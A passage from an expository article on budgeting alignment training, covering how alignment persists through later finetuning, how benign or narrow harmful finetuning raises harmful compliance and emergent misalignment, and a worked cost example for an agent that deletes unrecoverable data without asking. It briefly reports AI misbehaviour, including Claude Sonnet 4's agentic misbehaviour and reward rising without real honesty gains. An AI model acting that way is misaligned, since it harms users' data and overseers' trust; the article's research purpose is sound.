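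But this RL pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The result shows that the benefits of the documents and RL can add up, not that the documents' effect would survive RL that rewards bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in RL environments that encourage cheating.

### A value that faded

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the change persisted much less. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 2,500 documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. A comparison model trained on a similar number of questions and answers that showed the same concern. The test had 26 questions about situations affecting animals, and a judge model scored the answers on up to 13 aspects of moral reasoning. The researchers then finetuned both models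 on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

About five-sixths of the documents' advantage disappeared within the first 2,500 examples. After 5,000, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

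Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, however, both models' scores rose, and the comparison model's rose more. General instruction training seems to have made the models better at answering this kind of question, which helped to close the gap. The loss of the documents' effect is clearest in the first row of unrelated training, where the document-trained model's score fell by 29 points while the comparison model's barely changed.

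Some of the effect may also have survived in another experiment, in which Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on animal-welfare documents with one trained on documents about urban density. The animal-welfare model showed more compassion towards humans, and that difference remained after ordinary instruction finetuning.

### Unrelated examples differ in how much damage they do

Two equally large sets of harmless examples can weaken alignment to very different degrees. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of 3,000 from 15,000 ordinary instructions and finetuned two aligned models on each subset for three epochs. They chose the examples either at random or by the size of the gradient each one produced in the original model. The table shows how often the finetuned models then complied with harmful requests.

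| Examples used for finetuning | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were often tasks with very short answers, such as classification. An aligned assistant would usually have written something longer, so these examples required a bigger change in its output. Training on them also left the models closer to their pretrained versions, as measured by KL divergence.

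Bach and colleagues interpret this as elasticity at the level of single examples. A simpler explanation is that these examples produce larger gradients, so 3,000 of them change the model more than 3,000 others would. Limiting the size of the gradients didn't solve the problem, which suggests that their direction matters too. Either way, the number of later examples is a poor guide to how much alignment will survive unless the kind of example is also known.

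### Can earlier training protect against harmful finetuning?

Alignment pretraining did not clearly protect Tice and colleagues' models against narrow harmful data. The researchers used LoRA to finetune four versions of their model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four developed emergent misalignment, and no type of pretraining consistently reduced it. The version whose good behaviour survived 728 million tokens of unrelated text was as vulnerable as the others.

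RL that rewards good behaviour may do better. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The researchers then finetuned both this model and a version from before RL to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

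| Test | Version from before RL | Version with RL for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as intended. The main difference was that the bad behaviour spread less in the model with the RL. On the three tests outside medicine, the average fall was 0.36 without the RL and 0.10 with it.

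This comparison can't show that rewarding beneficial traits caused the difference, because Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't put a model with the same amount of ordinary RL through the harmful finetuning. They note that a large amount of RL of any kind might make behaviour harder to change. A higher starting score could also account for some of the result. In the two-outcome model, the same opposing training lowers a behaviour's rate by 40 percentage points if it starts at 90%, but by only 15 if it starts at 99%. Comparing changes in log-odds would help separate resistance to the finetuning from the effect of a higher starting score.

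### Why the results on persistence differ

The sharpest contrast is that the same pretrained models withstood a large amount of unrelated data but not narrow harmful datasets. The direction of the later training explains this difference. Training on Python exercises probably does little to a model's scores on questions about power-seeking, while training on bad advice changes them much more, and for the worse.

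Direction doesn't explain why concern for animals faded under unrelated training while the alignment of Tice and colleagues' models lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the stage of training matters. They gave their documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues put theirs into pretraining. But placing the documents before assistant training is not enough to preserve their effect. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,400 documents, and ordinary SFT afterwards still greatly reduced its compassion score.

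The amount of original training is a more likely reason. The animal-welfare documents contained about 5 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of alignment documents in their main model. Another version used only 500 million tokens, still about a hundred times the animal-welfare amount, added at the very end of pretraining. After assistant training, this version did almost as well, choosing the misaligned action 15.2% of the time compared with the main model's 13.2%.

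The ratio of later to earlier training doesn't fit the results nearly as well. The version trained on 500 million tokens of documents kept most of the benefit after about eight times as many tokens of SFT. The 5,000 instructions that erased the animal-welfare documents' advantage probably contained fewer tokens in total than the documents. To match them, the instructions would have had to average 1,000 tokens each, and instructions of this kind are usually much shorter.

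A change made with more finetuning data may appear to last longer partly because the behaviour's rate starts so close to 100% that later weakening barely lowers it. If later training lowers the log-odds of a behaviour by 2, its rate falls from 99% to 93%, or from 60% to 17%, and only the second drop would be obvious in a typical test. This can't fully explain Tice and colleagues' results, because 9% misalignment is far enough from zero for a log-odds change of 2 to show.

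The diversity of the documents may also have contributed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used one model and a fixed template to write their documents, and deliberately repeated key phrases, whereas Tice and colleagues had about 15 million documents, written by six models and based on 2,671 scenarios. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that repetition might protect a value from later training, but Huang and colleagues' results on refusals suggest the opposite. None of these experiments varied the diversity of documents while holding their number fixed, so it is still uncertain whether diversity makes the effects of document training last longer.

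The effect of later training depends on its method as well as its content. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment with the base model, SFT greatly reduced the compassion score, but RL with a model's ratings as the reward did not. This fits the earlier evidence that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. It also limits what we can conclude from Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, because documents that keep their effect through RL could still lose it after a lot of later SFT.

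## How should a budget for alignment training be set?

The number of examples a developer needs depends on the behaviour, the data, the model and the training that follows, so developers can't take it from a published curve. A safer approach is to train on small datasets first, measure how the results change with dataset size, and buy more data only while doubling the dataset again is worth the price. Testing needs its own share of the budget, which should also cover tests after all later training has finished.

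This example uses made-up numbers to show the steps. A company wants its AI agent to ask a human before deleting data that nobody can recover. Each demonstration costs $2 to write and check.

### Running the pilots

The company buys 4,000 demonstrations. It trains separate copies of the model on random subsets of 250 and 1,000 demonstrations and on the full set, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each run. It trains two copies at each size, with different random seeds, and averages their results. Quadrupling the size each time covers a wide range with few runs, while doubling it gives more detail near the likely final size.

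| Demonstrations | Deletes without asking, familiar tasks | Deletes without asking, unfamiliar tasks | Asks needlessly on harmless tasks | Rise in loss on pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 250 | 22% | 34% | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 18% | 3% | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | 1% | 10% | 6% | 0.04 |

The agent has almost nothing left to learn on familiar tasks, but about one time in ten on unfamiliar tasks, it still deletes data without asking. A company that looked only at familiar tasks would stop here. The agent is also asking more needless questions, and the company should decide before it sees the results how many it will accept.

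Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour as an agent shows why the unfamiliar tasks matter. Kutasov and colleagues report that most of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat.

### Finding the last doubling worth buying

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* suggests a quick estimate. The developer trains on half the data and on all of it, and expects the next doubling to bring about the same improvement. This is useful as a first guess, but it is too optimistic if the failure rate $r$ follows a power law in the number of examples $D$:

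$$r(D) = E + C D^{-\beta}$$

Each doubling then brings a smaller improvement than the last. For three sizes spaced by the same factor, with failure rates $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the floor $E$ is

$$E = \frac{r_1 r_3 - r_2^2}{r_1 + r_3 - 2r_2}$$

In the example, the rate on unfamiliar tasks fell by 16 points after one fourfold increase in demonstrations and by 8 after the next. If the drop keeps halving, another fourfold increase, to 16,000 demonstrations, should lower the rate by 4 points to 6%, and further increases would not bring it below 2%.

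Measurement error changes the forecast for 16,000 demonstrations less than it changes the estimated floor, which is the best rate the data could achieve. If the company had measured 19% instead of 18% at 1,000 demonstrations, it would have predicted 4.6% at 16,000 and an impossible floor of −3.5%. If it had measured 17%, it would have predicted 7.1% and a floor of 5.1%. Errors of one percentage point are common with 2,000 test answers at each size. Three pilots can therefore support a forecast one step ahead, but they can't establish the floor. The smallest pilot may also fall in the flat early part of the curve, so a fourth size would be a useful check.

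The fitted curve gives the price of each further improvement:

| Increase in demonstrations | Fall in failure rate | Cost of new data | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 2.3 points | $8,000 | $3,400 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 1.7 points | $16,000 | $9,700 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 1.2 points | $32,000 | $27,300 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling costs 2.8 times as much per point as the one before. If the company could lower the rate in some other way for $10,000 a point, it should stop at 16,000 demonstrations. Side effects may force it to stop sooner. Needless questions doubled between 1,000 and 4,000 demonstrations, and if they double again by 16,000, they will reach 12%. The company would then have to add examples of harmless deletions that the agent should carry out without asking.

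### Paying for measurement

A model can pass a test with no failures and still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, so 300 trials without a failure exclude only rates above 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. A model that complied with one request in a thousand would get a perfect score 73% of the time. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

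For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models' rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers. Telling 3% from 1% therefore takes about 765 per model. A developer with many pilots can save money by testing one control model very thoroughly and comparing every pilot with it. If the control's rate of 1% is almost exactly known, the one-sample formula in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives about 290 answers for each pilot. Both formulas are approximate at such low rates.

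If each prompt gets $m$ answers whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the total number of answers required is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With three answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from 765 answers to 1,530, spread over 510 prompts.

Sampling several answers per prompt is still useful for identifying which prompts cause trouble. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single Llama 3.1 8B answer differed from the majority verdict of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Using three answers reduced this to about 5%.

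In the invented example, the company tests six pilot models and the original. If each model gives 2,000 answers across the behavioural tests, at 50 cents an answer, one round costs $7,000. A second round after later training brings the total to $14,000, compared with $8,000 for the demonstrations. Measurement can take a smaller share of the budget in large projects. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) spent 10 to 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the training recipe for their 7-billion-parameter model.

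### Forecasting reinforcement learning

A developer can forecast an RL run from its own early results, without training on datasets of several sizes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how this works for mathematics. They fitted the average reward $R$ after an amount of computing $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

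$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. To fit the curve, they tried many combinations of $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, found the best $B$ for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when rewards rose quickly and did not yet follow the curve.

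The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted that the reward would level off at 0.645, and it levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a perfect score of 1.0. Also excluding the results before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but did not change the S-shaped curve's prediction.

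The fitted value of $B$ was 1.7, so the run would have 50% of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 76% after one more doubling, 91% after two and 97% after three. A developer can use such figures to decide when to stop training. The ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way in three repeated runs, so small differences in it may be noise.

Methods that learn quickly can level off at lower scores. In these experiments, small batches did better at first, but large ones eventually overtook them. A developer who chooses between methods after a short pilot should therefore compare the scores at which they are predicted to level off, as well as their current scores.

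A formula can fit the data closely and still give the wrong ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that many runs end before the plateau appears, and fits them with a straight line in the logarithm of computing power instead. Both formulas explained over 99% of the variation on average, although only one has a ceiling. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to twice the computing power used for fitting, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

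Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on held-out problems from the training dataset. In their small-batch runs, these scores kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. In alignment training, a model's reward for honest answers could likewise keep rising after its honesty elsewhere had stopped improving. The developer should therefore fit separate curves to the out-of-distribution test and to each important side effect.

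### Dividing the budget between stages

A developer may have to choose between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared the two in over 1,000 finetuning runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths. Each run used up to 20,000 examples in total, and the share used for SFT before DPO varied between runs.

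Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, a bigger share of preference data usually helped. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. Leaving out SFT hurt performance, especially in maths, because the pretrained model often answered in a word or two and DPO alone didn't teach it to write out its steps properly. Using under 10% of the budget for SFT largely fixed this.

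The best split between demonstrations and preference data can change with their prices. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference judgement from GPT-4o. Earlier estimates for human work were $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per judgement, a smaller relative difference. After some initial SFT, preference data remained the better purchase at most of the price ratios they tried. They used LoRA on models under 10 billion parameters and did not test safety or honesty, so a developer should treat their ratio of three preference pairs to one demonstration as a starting point for pilots.

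The exact ratio of supervised finetuning (SFT) data to reinforcement learning (RL) data may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, the nearly optimal ratios generally form a continuous range. With fewer than 5,000 examples, its results were noisy and sometimes got worse as data was added. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples of a protein task between SFT and RL. Models with 20 to 50% of the data in SFT scored between 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1 on unfamiliar cases, compared with 0.80 for RL alone and 0.32 for SFT alone.

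*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) divides computing power between SFT and RL, whereas *Balancing the Budget* divides labelled examples between SFT and DPO. This difference may explain why the two papers seem to contradict each other, since a larger finetuning budget favours SFT in the analytical model. A company short of expert annotators could therefore need a different division from one short of GPUs. The analytical model also favours RL more when the SFT data contain more errors, which is a reason to check the quality of demonstrations before deciding how many to buy.

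Published recipes show what developers have done in practice. The table gives the data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3:

| Stage | Size | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 examples | 89,642 (4.0%) |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 11,881 (5.9%) |
| RL | 104,869 prompts | No separate category |

On ten benchmarks, the average score was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after adding DPO, 71.9 after adding RL instead, and 74.1 with all three stages. The gains from DPO and RL therefore overlapped only slightly. These figures come from single runs, and none of the ten benchmarks measured safety.

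The same text can improve a model in one training stage and harm it in another. Ettinger and colleagues found that continuing SFT on the preferred responses from their DPO data lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on those responses paired with much worse ones raised it to 72.9. More pairs didn't always help, and the best number differed between tasks, so they tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

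The amount of safety data in a stage also does not reliably predict how the stage affects safety. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the safety score rose from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after 750 steps of RL and 83.6 after 2,300 steps. In the version without written reasoning, it fell from 92.1 after SFT to 89.5 at the end. The company in the example should measure deletions after every stage, including stages with no demonstrations about deletion.

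RL compute is divided further among generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a judge that uses a lot of compute leaves less for the other two. This matters for alignment, where a judge model often has to replace a simple automatic check.

### More data, better data, earlier training or refreshers

Better data is usually the first alternative to test, because a small pilot is enough and the possible savings are large (tenfold or more in Anthropic's experiments). Suppose the company pays $1 each to rewrite 1,000 demonstrations so that the agent explains why it asks first. If the failure rate on unfamiliar tasks then falls from 18% to 10%, the 1,000 rewritten examples work as well as 4,000 originals. Rewriting all 4,000 would cost $4,000 and might do as well as buying another 12,000 for $24,000. The fourfold saving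 might shrink at lower failure rates, so the company would need to test the full rewritten set before relying on it.

The amount of alignment data is harder to test when the data goes into pretraining, because a fair pilot would have to repeat at least a scaled-down version of the later training for each amount. Tice and colleagues, for example, followed their alignment documents with 2.1 million supervised finetuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Adding documents at the end of pretraining is a reasonable compromise, since it worked almost as well in their experiments and lets several pilots share one pretrained model. This approach makes most sense for broad values that many later models will need. For a narrow habit such as asking before deleting, demonstrations are easier to revise.

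Refreshers are further examples of the behaviour, either mixed into later training or given in short rounds between stages. Earlier results on replay, and on instruction data that happened to contain a few refusals, suggest that a small share of such examples can do much to preserve the behaviour. These results don't show how often to repeat refreshers or how many examples to use each time.

Suppose the company's later coding training raises the failure rate on unfamiliar tasks from 10% to 17%. The company could rerun that training with 400 of its existing demonstrations mixed in as refreshers, which would require no new data. It should first check the coding data for examples that teach the opposite behaviour. In the simple mixing model from the section on number and share, 50 examples of deleting without asking would require 450 refreshers to keep the agent asking 90% of the time, so removing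 the 50 would be less work.

Whichever of these options the company tries, it should compare them by the failure rate after all later training.

### Do pilots on small models carry over to large ones?

Small models are more reliable for choosing between datasets than for predicting how much data a large model needs. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data often affected the predictions of small and large models in similar ways, even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. A small model's log-probabilities can therefore help a developer compare datasets even when its success rate is no better than chance.

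The test has to suit the small model, however. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that small models predict the reasoning performance of large ones well when the test text resembles both their pretraining data and the target task. The predictions get worse as the text becomes less familiar. This seriously limits the use of small models for alignment, where the important tests are often deliberately unfamiliar.

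The amount of training carries over less well from one model to another. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute. It is also uncertain whether side effects carry over, since emergent misalignment differed greatly between models and the most harmful examples for one model were often not the most harmful for another.

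Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. They still tried four learning rates for SFT on the large model and ran each later stage several times. A company could likewise use a small model to discard weak datasets, then train the large model on two different amounts of data from the best one. Two amounts are too few to fit a new curve, but they can show whether the large model improves about as much as the small one did. If it doesn't, or if a new side effect appears, the company needs to test a third amount on the large model before it commits the rest of the budget.
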